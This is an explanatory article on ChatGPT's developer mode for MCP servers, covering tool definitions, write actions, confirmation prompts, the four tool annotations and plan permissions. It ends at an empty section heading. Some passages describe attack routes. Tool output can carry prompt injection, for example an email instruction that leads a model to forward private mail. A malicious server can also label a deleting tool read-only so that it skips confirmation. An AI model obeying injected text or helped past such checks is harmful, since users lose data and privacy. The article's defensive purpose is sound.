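# Developer modes for chatbot connectors: write actions, confirmation prompts and unverified tools

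## How a chatbot calls a remote tool

A connector links a chatbot to an outside service such as a calendar, a mail account or a customer database. The chatbot can look things up in the service and often can also take write actions, which create, change, delete, send or share something outside the conversation. Connectors usually come from a directory of services that the chatbot's maker has approved. Developer mode, a setting in ChatGPT, lets an account connect servers that its maker, OpenAI, has never reviewed and use all their tools, including those that write. By default, ChatGPT shows a confirmation prompt before a write, and the user approves or refuses the proposed action. How much this protects the user depends on what happens before and after the prompt appears.

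### The protocol and the parties to a call

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. Until then, every new data source had needed a custom link. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) proposed replacing these links with one shared protocol. A developer who wants a calendar to work with chatbots can write a single MCP server, a program that offers tools to an assistant and carries out the assistant's calls to them. Any assistant that supports MCP can then use that server. ChatGPT, Claude and programming environments such as Visual Studio Code all support the protocol, according to the MCP project's introduction.

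Five parties take part in a call:

- The user types a request.
- The assistant is the application that receives it, for instance ChatGPT.
- The model is the language model inside the assistant. It reads text and produces text, and it has no other way of acting on the world.
- The MCP server offers the tools. Each tool is one operation, such as creating an event.
- The service behind the server, here the calendar system, holds the actual data.

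The server and the service it connects to can belong to different people. When Anthropic launched the protocol, it shared ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, three services it does not own. A connector with a familiar service's name may therefore use a server that someone else wrote.

The Model Context Protocol documentation calls the assistant the "host". For each server, the host creates a "client", a component that maintains the connection. A server can run locally, on the user's computer, or remotely, where the assistant reaches it over the internet. ChatGPT's developer mode connects to remote servers.

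### The tool list

A user who has connected a calendar server might ask for a 30-minute meeting with Alice and Bob at 3 p.m. Pacific time the next day. *ChatGPT Developer mode*, OpenAI's guide for developers, gives this request as an example and has the model use a tool named `Calendar.create_event`.

The work starts before the user types anything. The assistant sends the server a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns a definition of each tool it offers. Below is one such definition for an invented calendar server, in the format that the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) prescribes:

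```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "title": "Create calendar event",
  "description": "Create an event and email an invitation to each attendee. Use this for meetings, not for personal reminders.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": { "type": "string" },
      "start": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Date and time with UTC offset"
      },
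      "duration_minutes": { "type": "integer" },
      "attendees": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": { "type": "string" },
        "description": "Email addresses"
      }
    },
    "required": ["title", "start", "duration_minutes"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false }
}
```

The `name` is the identifier that a call must repeat exactly. The `title` is a label for people, and a server can add icons for them too. The `description` is free text about what the tool does. The `inputSchema` lists each input, its type and whether it is required, using JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. The `annotations` are the server's own labels for the kind of effect its tool has; here they mark the tool as not read-only. A definition can also include an `outputSchema`, which specifies the structure of the result.

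A tool's name has to be unique only within its own server. Two connected servers may both offer a `create_event` tool, so the protocol's maintainers advise assistants to prefix each tool's name with a label for its server, as in OpenAI's `Calendar.create_event`.

A server can later add tools to its list or rewrite their descriptions, and it can return a shorter list to a user who has granted it fewer permissions. In ChatGPT's developer mode, the user can refresh a connector to fetch the updated list and can turn off individual tools.

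Next the assistant adds the tool definitions from all connected servers to the model's context, the text that the model works from when it produces its next words. The context also includes the conversation so far. A server can also provide a field named `instructions` for guidance that covers several tools, such as the order in which to call them. OpenAI advises developers to make the first 512 characters of that field understandable on their own.

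### From request to result

Now the user asks for the meeting. The model compares the request with the definitions, settles on `create_event` and produces the tool's name and a set of inputs. The assistant wraps these in a standard envelope, and the complete call looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_event",
    "arguments": {
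      "title": "Meeting with Alice and Bob",
      "start": "2026-10-08T15:00:00-07:00",
      "duration_minutes": 30,
      "attendees": ["alice@example.com", "bob@example.com"]
    }
  }
}
```

The schema requires a title, and the user didn't give one, so the model made one up. It also converted "tomorrow at 3 p.m. Pacific" into a calendar date and a UTC offset. Checking the call against the schema can catch a missing start time or a word where a number belongs, but it can't confirm that this is the meeting the user had in mind. The call would still fit the schema if the date were wrong by a day.

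At this point the model has only written text, and the calendar has not changed. The assistant intercepts the call and can either send it to the server immediately or hold it and show the user a confirmation prompt.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require a person to approve each tool call. Tools are designed to be "model-controlled", so a model can find and call them without a person picking each one. The MCP specification states that a human "should" always be able to deny a call, which in a technical standard is a strong recommendation but weaker than "must". The host is responsible for enforcing consent, so in practice the decision depends on the assistant's maker and the settings it offers.

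Once the call goes through, the server's code should check the inputs. It then has the calendar service create the event and send the invitations. If something is missing, the server can reply with a request for more input, such as a form for choosing between two calendars. The assistant then repeats the call with the answer attached. The form can look much like the confirmation prompt the assistant produces to hold back a call, but its wording comes from the server.

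Finally the server returns a result, which in the simplest case is a line of text:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Created event evt_4821. Sent 2 invitations."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The assistant adds the server's line of text to the conversation, and the model uses it to generate a reply saying that the meeting is in the calendar. That line is the only evidence for the reply. It also enters the same context as the user's words, which makes prompt injection possible, where the model follows text in a tool's output as if the user had written it.

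The server reports failures in two ways. If the call names a tool that does not exist, or the request is malformed, the server returns a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. If the tool exists but can't do the job, for example because the start time is in the past, the server returns a result with `isError` set to true and an explanation, and the model can correct the input and try again. A call to the wrong tool may not produce either error. If the model had picked a tool that sets a private reminder, the server would have set the reminder and reported success without notifying Alice or Bob.

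The identifier `evt_4821` matters if the user goes on to ask for 45 minutes instead of 30. The revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) dated 28 July removed sessions, so a server can no longer count on the connection to keep track of which event came last. The model has to copy the identifier out of the earlier result and into the new call, and a slip there would change some other event. (The same revision dropped the opening handshake, named `initialize`, that older guides describe.)

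### What the model sees and what the user sees

The model receives a tool's name, description and input schema, then the result after the call. MCP does not specify how an assistant manages the model's context, so products may differ in whether they also give the model other fields, such as the title and annotations.

In an ordinary conversation, the user sees only the request, some sign that a tool is running, and the model's account of the outcome. ChatGPT's developer mode lets the user expand any call and read its complete input and output as JSON, which is enough to catch a wrong date or a stray address. But the input and output don't include the tool's description, which is part of its definition, so the user can't see there the text that led the model to choose that tool.

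Neither of them sees the server's code, because the reply to `tools/list` consists of definitions and the program that runs when a call arrives stays on the server. So the model chooses a tool based on text alone. OpenAI's *Define tools*, written for developers who build servers, says that the model uses descriptions to decide when a tool fits a request, and that a good description explains when to use the tool and how it differs from similar ones.

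OpenAI also asks developers to write down the side effects of each tool they plan, meaning the data or outside state that the tool can change. An MCP tool definition has no separate field for side effects, but the developer can put them in the description, and the annotations convey them very coarsely. In the calendar example, the only sign that `create_event` sends email is half a sentence in the description. Without it, the code would still send the invitations, but nothing would indicate this to a model asked only to block out half an hour and note who might come. A careless developer can cause this by changing the code and forgetting to update the description, and a dishonest one can do it on purpose, but the definition would look the same in both cases.

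### Access and permission

OAuth is the web standard behind most pages that ask a person to let one program into an account held with another, and it limits what the connection can do. The user signs in to the calendar service and grants a set of rights, called scopes, and the server can do nothing beyond them in that account. The assistant's own settings determine when it asks the user for confirmation. OpenAI explains in *Connected apps in ChatGPT* that changing these settings does not add to or reduce an app's access.

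A calendar connection with read-only scopes cannot create a meeting, even if the assistant allows every call. If the connection has full rights over the calendar, a single call can delete next month's appointments. To revoke the access, the user has to disconnect the service or have an administrator disable it.

### Connector, app, plugin

OpenAI has renamed these links once and later rearranged the directory that lists them, so its older documents are confusing to read beside the newer ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list the dates of these changes.

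| Period | OpenAI's usual word for the link | Where ChatGPT's settings list it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 18 December 2025 | Connector | Apps & Connectors |
| 18 December 2025 to 8 July 2026 | App | Apps |
| From 9 July 2026 | App, usually inside a plugin | Plugins |

OpenAI opened an app directory on 18 December 2025, and connectors appeared there as apps. A plugin directory replaced it on 9 July 2026. A plugin can contain one or more apps, skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task), or both. Some plugins contain only skills and connect to nothing. Users' existing connections continued after the July change.

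The old terms are still in use. OpenAI's developer-mode guide uses "create an app" for adding an MCP server, and a few lines later it calls the same kind of link a connector. "App" is the easier word to misread in documents from 2025. In October of that year, OpenAI released a Slack connector, which brought Slack messages into ChatGPT, on the same day as a ChatGPT app for Slack, which let people talk to ChatGPT from inside Slack. Only the connector is an app in the present sense.

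## What developer mode allows and who can turn it on

OpenAI's developer guide defines developer mode as full support for MCP tools, "both read and write". The mode removes both the need for a review by OpenAI and the limit on tools that change data.

The restrictions on unreviewed connectors and on write actions can be lifted separately. A connector from OpenAI's directory has passed a review but may still be able to write. For example, the iCloud plugins that OpenAI released on 27 October 2026 can update calendar events. A custom server may offer only read tools, and on some plans ChatGPT may block any others.

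| Connection | Has OpenAI reviewed the server? | Can its tools write? |
|---|---|---|
| Connector from the directory | Yes | Some can |
| Custom server with read-only access | No | No |
| Custom server with full access | No | Yes |

Read-only access to a custom server still sends information out. To search, the model sends the server a query, which may contain details from the conversation. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) advises organisations to treat any data sent to a custom server as shared externally.

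Some features are read-only even where the plan allows writes. They include deep research, which works through many sources to produce a long report, and company knowledge, which searches an organisation's own material. OpenAI's help page *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, last updated in late October 2026, describes both limits.

A person who connects a server adds it to their own account. Only an organisation's administrators can publish the connection to colleagues in the same workspace, which is the ChatGPT account a company or school shares. The server then appears in the workspace's list of approved apps, but this means that the organisation has approved it, and OpenAI still hasn't reviewed it.

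### The launch in September 2025

In August 2025, ChatGPT's connectors mostly looked things up. OpenAI's release notes for that month add Box, Dropbox and Notion to the services that Plus subscribers could search from a chat. Organisations could already connect their own servers, but with tight limits. *MCP server tools now in ChatGPT* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, announced developer mode as a beta. In a reply, a user with a Team workspace (now called Business) complained that custom connectors could use only `search`, which finds documents, and `fetch`, which retrieves them.

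The new mode gave ChatGPT access to all of a server's other tools. InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* gives the examples of updating tickets in the project tracker Jira and writing to a database. VentureBeat described an OpenAI video in which ChatGPT checked a balance at the payment company Stripe and then, after a confirmation step, created an invoice. In a second demonstration, ChatGPT refunded a customer through Stripe and used a separate connector, from the automation company Zapier, to send a message about the refund in Slack. ChatGPT decided the order of the calls.

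OpenAI called developer mode "powerful but dangerous" and named three dangers: prompt injection, model mistakes during writes that could destroy data, and malicious servers built to steal information. Reading a proposed call carefully helps most against the model's mistakes, which often show in the inputs. It helps less against a malicious server, which may misuse ordinary inputs.

A year later the warning was still in the developer guide, with "apps" in place of "connectors". OpenAI's June 2026 whitepaper for business customers leaves out the word "dangerous" and describes the mode only as powerful. It also adds a new risk. A custom server can now display its own forms and buttons inside the chat, and misleading ones could encourage the user to do something unsafe.

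### Connecting a server

The October help page gives the following procedure, which works on the web and not in the mobile apps:

1. Open Plugins, select the plus button and choose "Add custom MCP server".
2. Enter a name and, if wanted, a description.
3. Enter the server's address, or choose a tunnel to a private server.
4. Set up authentication.
5. Read the risk warning and tick "I understand and want to continue".
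6. Select "Create as a plugin" and review the tools that ChatGPT finds.
7. Install the plugin, start a new conversation, type @ and pick the plugin.

The address must be reachable from the internet. Early users who ran a server on their own computer used forwarding services such as ngrok, which give a local program a public address. OpenAI now offers Secure MCP Tunnel, which connects a server on a private network without exposing it to the public internet.

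The developer guide lists OAuth, no authentication, and a mix of the two as authentication options. Anyone who knows the address of a server without authentication can call its tools, which may be fine for public information but is a poor choice for a customer database. With mixed authentication, ChatGPT can fetch the tool list without a sign-in, and each tool's definition specifies whether calling it requires one.

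A common problem with OAuth connectors is that they work during testing but later stop until the user signs in again. This can happen when the service's first authorisation expires and ChatGPT has no refresh token, a credential that renews access without another sign-in. Many services issue a refresh token only if the connection requests the `offline_access` scope.

In the current procedure, ChatGPT discovers the tools after the user creates the plugin. In an older procedure, which the help page still describes for existing workspaces, the user presses a "Scan Tools" button before creating the app. OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* recommends that developers first call each tool with MCP Inspector, a program that connects to the server without a language model. If a tool fails there, the fault is in the server and not in the model's choice of tool or inputs.

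Each app's details page has switches for its individual tools. Turning some off is useful when a server offers both lookups and deletions and the user wants only lookups. It can also make the connector more reliable. One early user on OpenAI's forum, whose server had more than 70 tools, found that ChatGPT worked significantly better with about half of them disabled.

The last step is choosing the connector in a chat. In the developer guide's procedure, the user picks "Developer mode" from a menu and selects apps for the conversation. With the newer method, the user mentions an app with @, and the selection covers only that message. The user can keep discussing results already in the chat, but has to mention the app again when a follow-up needs new data or another action.

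### One switch or a warning for each server

Step 5 is recent. On 8 August 2026, OpenAI's testing instructions still required developers to turn on developer mode under "Security and login" in the settings before adding a server. OpenAI's *Quickstart* had the same requirement on 19 August, as did the developer guide on 24 September. The help page, as updated in late October, drops it. Users add servers directly from Plugins and acknowledge a risk warning for each one. By 24 November, OpenAI had removed the switch from the testing instructions too.

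The change may not have reached every account. Adobe's *Test your LLM App as a ChatGPT plugin* tells customers to enable developer mode if their account requires it.

A single switch requires users to make the decision before they have a particular server in mind. Someone might turn it on for the example in the Quickstart, a server whose only tool rolls dice, and months later connect one that can delete customer records. The August instructions describe no further warning at that point. A checkbox for each server lets users decide when they know whose server it is, so they have at least something specific to consider.

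The switch kept custom servers away from people who had not looked for them, because the option to add one did not work until the user had found the setting. If someone now follows instructions on a stranger's web page to paste an address into ChatGPT, the only remaining barrier is a box to tick. People who connect many servers will tick it many times. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site, that developer mode came with plenty of warnings but that people pay little attention to them.

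The order of the steps weakens the new warning further. Users accept the risk in step 5, before they see the server's tools in step 6 and can tell whether it reads a calendar or issues refunds. Moving the warning after the tool list, and naming the tools that write, would give users more information for judging the risk. The current per-server warning is an improvement for people who already used developer mode but a weaker barrier for everyone else.

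OpenAI's developer-mode guide carried an "Elevated Risk" label in June 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 13 February, introduced this common label for a short list of features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the label means that using the feature brings risks, most often prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. OpenAI offers such features as optional early access, outside its standard representations and warranties, and may remove a label once it judges the risk reasonably mitigated.

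By contrast, Lockdown Mode, an optional setting from the same announcement, turns off or limits features that connect ChatGPT to the web and outside services, including live connectors. OpenAI first offered it to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June 2026.

### What an organisation can restrict

In a workspace, the right to add a custom server depends on the plan and the person's role. On OpenAI's Business plan, only owners and administrators can create and publish these connections. On Enterprise and Edu, administrators can also give selected members a permission named "Create plugins with MCPs". They do this through role-based access control, which attaches rights to roles, such as developer, instead of to individual people. Members with the permission can connect and test a server, but only an owner or administrator can publish it.

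The June whitepaper is stricter and allows only owners and administrators to add a custom server. Its stated reason is to prevent regular users from adding unvetted integrations by accident. The newer help page keeps part of this protection for Enterprise and Edu, where nobody else can use a member's test connection until an administrator publishes it.

Suppose a company has built a server for its customer database, with tools to look up, edit and delete records. On Enterprise or Edu, the administrator who publishes it can use "Configure Actions" to leave deletion off and "Configure Access" to offer the app only to the support team. ChatGPT works from a frozen copy of the tool list, so if the developers later add a tool for merging records, it stays off until an administrator refreshes the list and enables it. Each member of the support team must still link their own database account before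 using the app.

After an app is published, administrators can limit what it can do through a setting named "Action control", if the app supports it. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists three options: all actions, only read actions, or a custom selection. With a custom selection, the administrator also chooses whether tools added later will all be enabled, all be disabled, or be enabled only if they are read-only. Separate permission levels determine when ChatGPT asks before taking an action.

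Plugins, which add another layer of control, are off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces and on by default in Business workspaces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe a change on 8 October that lets administrators make a plugin available, install it or disable it for each role. Access to the app inside the plugin is still controlled separately, so an employee can have a plugin installed and be unable to use it.

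### Which plans include write access

OpenAI's own documents are inconsistent about who may use a custom server's write tools. At launch, VentureBeat reported that developer mode was for Plus and Pro, the two paid plans for individuals, and by October 2025 InfoQ listed five plans. Some users in the launch thread then reported that they were back to search and fetch only, and asked OpenAI whether this was a bug or a decision. In June 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Setup and Configuration*, the software company Boomi's guide for its customers, listed individual subscribers as having read-only access.

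| Document | Date | Read and write | Read only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | September 2025 | Plus, Pro | None listed |
| InfoQ | October 2025 | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, Education | None listed |
| OpenAI, developer guide | 4 June 2026 | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, Education | None listed |
| Boomi | June 2026 | Business, Enterprise, Education | Plus, Pro |
| OpenAI, developer guide | 24 September 2026 | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, Education | None listed |
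| OpenAI, help page | Late October 2026 | Business, Enterprise, Edu | Pro (Plus not mentioned) |

The two OpenAI pages would be consistent if every paid plan in OpenAI's developer guide could turn the mode on but only the organisational plans got the write tools. Boomi's guide describes the rules this way. But the developer guide also says that any tool a server exposes is available, including write tools, with no exception for Plus or Pro.

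The guide is hard to dismiss as out of date, because OpenAI revised it between June and September, changing the location of the switch but not the list of plans. Still, the help page is probably the better source on current policy, since it is about a month newer and answers the question about Pro directly. Pro subscribers should expect read-only access, but the answer for Plus subscribers is unclear.

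Testing a write action may not show whether a plan allows it, either. In *Write actions blocked on custom MCP server* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, the owner of a Business workspace describes a server whose read tools worked while every write call failed before reaching it. The owner got an error message citing OpenAI's safety checks, but the workspace's developer-mode setting also had an "Enterprise" badge and no switch. One respondent pointed out that Business includes write access and that ChatGPT may block especially risky actions. Another claimed that everyone has write access and that the Enterprise feature is the ability to turn developer mode off. Both of OpenAI's pages list Business as having full access, but the owner still could not tell whether the plan or a safety check was stopping the calls.

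## What counts as a write action, and who decides

ChatGPT can ask for confirmation before a write action, or limit an account to read tools, only if it can identify which tools write. It cannot inspect the server's code, so it depends heavily on labels from the server's author.

### Effects outside the conversation

A tool call is a write action if it creates, changes, deletes, sends or shares something outside the conversation. The tool's name doesn't matter, so a call to `get_report` is a write action if it also emails the report to a manager. Summarising a document in the chat is not a write action, because it doesn't change the document or share the summary with anyone else.

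Not every write is dangerous. The harm from a mistaken call depends more on whether it destroys existing data, whether the user can undo it and whether other people see the effect. These properties vary separately:

| Action | Write? | Removes or overwrites data? | Hard to undo? | Visible to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer's address | No | No | No | No |
| Save a draft email | Yes | No | No | No |
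| Move a private file to the trash | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Delete a private file permanently | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the time of a shared meeting | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send an email | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

An assistant that warned only about deletions would give no warning before sending an email, even though the sender can't take it back once the recipient has read it.

### The four annotations

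MCP has four annotations for describing a tool's effects, which its maintainers added in March 2025. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a reference page generated from the current schema, defines them as follows:

| Annotation | If true | If false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify it | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes | The tool only adds things | True |
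| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | Repeating a call may have a further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended range of outside entities, as a web search does | The tool works in a closed domain, as a memory tool does | True |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false. Setting a meeting's length to 45 minutes is idempotent, because doing it again changes nothing. Creating the meeting is not, because Alice and Bob could each get two invitations if the connection dropped and the assistant retried the call.

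MCP has no annotation for "hard to undo", and OpenAI uses `destructiveHint` for this. In the MCP schema, destructive changes are the opposite of additive ones, so sending an email would count as non-destructive. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, which apply to plugins submitted for its public directory, require `destructiveHint: true` for any irreversible outcome, including messages the sender cannot undo. The `create_event` tool from the calendar example, which adds an event and emails invitations, would be non-destructive under the schema's wording and probably destructive under OpenAI's. OpenAI's reading is more useful for deciding when to warn someone, but a developer whose server works with several assistants can publish only one value for `destructiveHint`.

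All four annotations default to the most cautious value. The calendar example sets only `readOnlyHint: false`, so an assistant that applies the defaults has to assume that `create_event` may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external systems. It has to assume the same about a tool with no annotations. In developer mode, ChatGPT likewise treats any tool without `readOnlyHint` as a write. If the tool only reads data, the user sees an unnecessary confirmation prompt, but treating unlabeled tools as read-only could let a deletion run without confirmation.

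Unlabelled tools are common because annotations are optional. In a 16 March post on annotations as a vocabulary for risk, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported that many servers omit them and that assistants differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

### The server labels itself

The protocol doesn't check a server's labels against its code. As the Model Context Protocol post points out, a server can set `readOnlyHint: true` and still delete the user's files.

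For this reason, the Model Context Protocol specification requires assistants to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It only recommends human approval of tool calls, using "should" rather than "must". The protocol's schema adds that assistants should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

According to the Model Context Protocol post, this restriction came out of a disagreement during the original review. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an assistant could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted assistants to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each assistant decide how much weight to give it.

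Part of the answer to Spahr-Summers is that an assistant can safely believe an unknown server's labels when they make it more careful. If the server labels a tool as a write, believing it risks only an unnecessary confirmation prompt. `readOnlyHint: true` would make the assistant less careful, so it should ignore that label unless it trusts the server.

Developer mode fits this rule poorly. It exists to connect servers that OpenAI has not reviewed, yet OpenAI tells developers that ChatGPT respects `readOnlyHint`. This is consistent with the rule if connecting a server counts as trusting it, and the Model Context Protocol project says that most assistants do treat installation this way. But connecting a server in ChatGPT is weak evidence of trust, since users accept the risk warning before they see the tool list.

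Someone other than the server's author could assign the labels. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg in which the person configuring the assistant marks each tool. Red means the tool exposes the model to untrusted instructions, and blue means it can do something an attacker should never be able to trigger. The assistant then avoids using the two colours together. A dishonest server author can't choose the colours, but the person configuring the assistant has to review every tool and may have only its description to judge by.

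ChatGPT's workspace administrators already make some of these decisions when they switch off individual tools. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its tools, which about 17% of users turn on, according to the Model Context Protocol post. The same post reports that no MCP assistant yet shows annotations in its approval prompts, so the person deciding whether to approve a call may not know that the server has marked the tool as destructive.

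### When a label is wrong

A read can easily be mislabelled as a write. *My MCP Tools Were Showing as Write Tools in ChatGPT Dev Mode*, by the developer Taylor, describes a server that only fetched data from the blogging site dev.to. ChatGPT listed all its tools as writes because Taylor had not labelled them. Adding `readOnlyHint` and `openWorldHint` fixed the problem.

This mistake can limit where a tool can be used, as well as cause extra prompts. ChatGPT's company knowledge feature can use a server's read-only tools, and OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* instructs developers to mark them with `readOnlyHint: true`. A lookup tool without the label may therefore be unavailable to that feature.

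Correct labels do not always help. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that ChatGPT showed a "write" badge on tools with `readOnlyHint: true` and asked for approval each time the tools ran. Setting `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` to false made no difference. A second user had the same problem, and neither knew the cause. ChatGPT sometimes asks for approval before a read, so the prompts alone could be deliberate, but the badge suggests that it had classified the tools as writes. If the users had added the labels after connecting the server, ChatGPT might have been using an old copy of the tool list.

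If a write action is labeled read-only, the confirmation prompt may never appear. Suppose a developer changes `get_report` so that it also emails the report to a manager, but forgets to change the label. The user asks for the report, gets it, and may learn about the email only when the manager replies. If ChatGPT uses `readOnlyHint` to decide which actions are reads, the wrong label could also let the action run where an administrator has allowed only reads.

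A read-only OAuth scope blocks changes in the outside service, but it can't stop the server from sending an email through another system the server's owner controls.

### Hard cases

In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, ManuelDario asks how to label a tool named `get-checkout-link`. OpenAI had rejected the app five times, most recently in part because of its annotations. The tool creates or retrieves a checkout link or session at an outside payment provider. It doesn't place an order or charge anyone, and the user completes the purchase separately.

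A respondent signing as Mark G. recommended `readOnlyHint: true`, arguing that the tool creates and changes no data. But the developer had just said that it "creates or retrieves" a link or session, and under OpenAI's review rules a tool that can create anything is not read-only. The tool therefore performs a write, though a minor one, whenever it creates a session. The developer could label both actions accurately by splitting the tool in two, one to retrieve an existing link and one to create a new link. The most important decision for the user, whether to pay, comes later on the provider's page.

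In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim describes a tool that only opens a session on its own server. The session is a stored record that later calls can act on, and the server regularly clears these records. Hyunje_kim had labelled the tool read-only and suspected that this was why OpenAI had rejected the app. The developer planned to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` to false.

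That correction follows OpenAI's rules, but a prompt before such a call would protect very little. A prompt would also add little protection before a call to `create_basket`, an example tool in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification that creates an empty shopping basket and returns its identifier. Such tools may become more common now that MCP no longer has sessions of its own.

OpenAI's rules are even stricter about record-keeping, since they say that a tool that writes logs is not read-only. But OpenAI's server-building guide also tells developers to log enough to investigate failures. Taken literally, the rule means that a server that logged its lookups for this reason couldn't have any read-only tools. The rule makes sense only if it excludes the records a server keeps about its own operation. A call whose purpose is to add an entry, such as a note in a patient's file, is clearly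 a write.

With a general database tool, the label has to cover very different calls. The Model Context Protocol specification includes a tool named `execute_sql`, which runs any query in SQL, the usual language for databases. Either of these lines could be its input:

```sql
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Leeds';
DELETE FROM customers WHERE city = 'Leeds';
```

The same tool can run a line that lists the customers in Leeds or a line that deletes them. It has one set of annotations for both, so the annotations have to describe the most harmful thing it can do. OpenAI requires `destructiveHint: true` even if a tool is destructive "in only select modes". An assistant that warns before every use of a destructive tool will therefore also warn before every lookup with this one.

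OpenAI recommends several focused tools over one with many unrelated modes. For a database, this could mean one tool for deletions and a separate `search_customers` tool that connects through a read-only account. Without the restricted account, the read-only label would be accurate only if the server caught every query that makes a change.

Another possible solution is to add annotations that can change from one call to the next. MCP's interest group on annotations lists whether to do this among its open questions, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The server could then label the `SELECT` query read-only and the `DELETE` query destructive, but this would help only if the server were honest.

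A web search raises the same difficulty without changing any data. Suppose a user pastes a hospital letter into the chat and asks about a drug. The model could search for the drug's name alone, or add the patient's name and diagnosis. `readOnlyHint: true` is the correct label for the search tool in both cases, but the longer query shares private information with an outside service.

Every tool call sends its inputs to a server, so if that alone counted as sharing, every read would be a write. It is more sensible to classify a call by the information its inputs reveal. A search that includes a patient's details has the effect of a write, even though the tool only reads.

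ChatGPT also asks for confirmation before some reads. In *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, a developer complains that an app with only read-only tools triggered a prompt at every call. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff explains that labeling a tool read-only doesn't automatically exempt it, because read tools can still leak data to servers. The Model Context Protocol specification similarly recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks.

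A tool's risk also depends on the other tools in the conversation. The Model Context Protocol post gives the example of `search_emails`. If the assistant can also send messages, an instruction hidden in an email could lead the model to read private mail and forward it, and no label on `search_emails` can describe that combination.

### What "open world" means

The meaning of `openWorldHint` has been the hardest to define, and OpenAI has described it in several ways. The submission guidelines require it for tools that interact with external systems, accounts or public platforms, or that create publicly visible content. *Define tools*, the planning guide, reserves it for tools that can affect public or external systems. The server-building guide applies it to tools that access the public internet or open-ended outside entities, and lets tools limited to a private account or workspace set it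 to false.

The forum has two more definitions of the label. Mark G. told ManuelDario to use it for any tool that connects to something outside the local sandbox, such as an external API. In Hyunje_kim's thread, a respondent who appears to work on OpenAI's reviews conceded that the label is not very well defined, but took it to mean that other people can see the tool's effects. Under that reading, sending a Slack message counts but updating the user's own daily digest does not.

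Read literally, these definitions give different values for ordinary tools:

| Definition | Web search | Lookup in a private account at an outside service | Message to a colleague in a private workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP schema | True | Probably false | Unclear |
| OpenAI's submission guidelines | True | True | True |
| OpenAI's planning guide | False | False | True |
| Mark G. on the forum | True | True | True |
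| Reply to Hyunje_kim | False | False | True |
| OpenAI's server-building guide | True | False | Probably false |

The planning guide's wording would exclude web search from open-world tools, even though the guide refers developers to the schema for exact definitions and the schema gives web search as its example. A search changes nothing, but its results can contain text from strangers, and the Model Context Protocol project says the label exists partly to warn assistants about such text. The server-building guide's wording is closer to this purpose, but it is less helpful for messages, because a mistaken message to a whole company may do harm without leaving a private workspace.

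ManuelDario responded to the confusion by marking every tool in the app as open-world. This is safe for users, but when every tool has the same label, an assistant can't use it to identify which ones need more care.

### Labels in OpenAI's review

OpenAI's *Submit plugins* requires developers who want a listing in the company's directory to set `readOnlyHint`, `openWorldHint` and `destructiveHint` on every MCP tool. `idempotentHint` is optional, though the reply to Hyunje_kim strongly recommends it. The developer presses "Scan Tools" to import the values from the server, then writes a justification for each one, so a server with 20 tools needs 60 justifications.

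A developer's justification in the form cannot change a tool's label. If the server publishes `readOnlyHint: false` for a tool the developer considers "functionally read-only", OpenAI tells the developer to correct the server and scan it again. After publication, OpenAI rescans the server periodically and holds back any changed tool definition, including its labels, until it passes automated checks.

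OpenAI calls incorrect or missing labels a common cause of rejection, but developers complain that the rejections do not identify the tool at fault. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a developer who has been rejected four times describes having to guess at the problem and wait one to two weeks after each attempt.

*MCP submission still blocked* (2026) reports that the form returned an error requiring the three labels, although MCP Inspector showed them all in place. The user later fixed it with a few lines of code that set each label explicitly. *MCP submission blocked* reports the same error with every justification filled in.

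These requirements apply to public plugins. For private or workspace-only tools, OpenAI directs developers to a custom server connection, which involves no submission. If a developer connecting such a server sets `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes records, no OpenAI reviewer has checked the label against what the tool does.

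## When the assistant asks before acting

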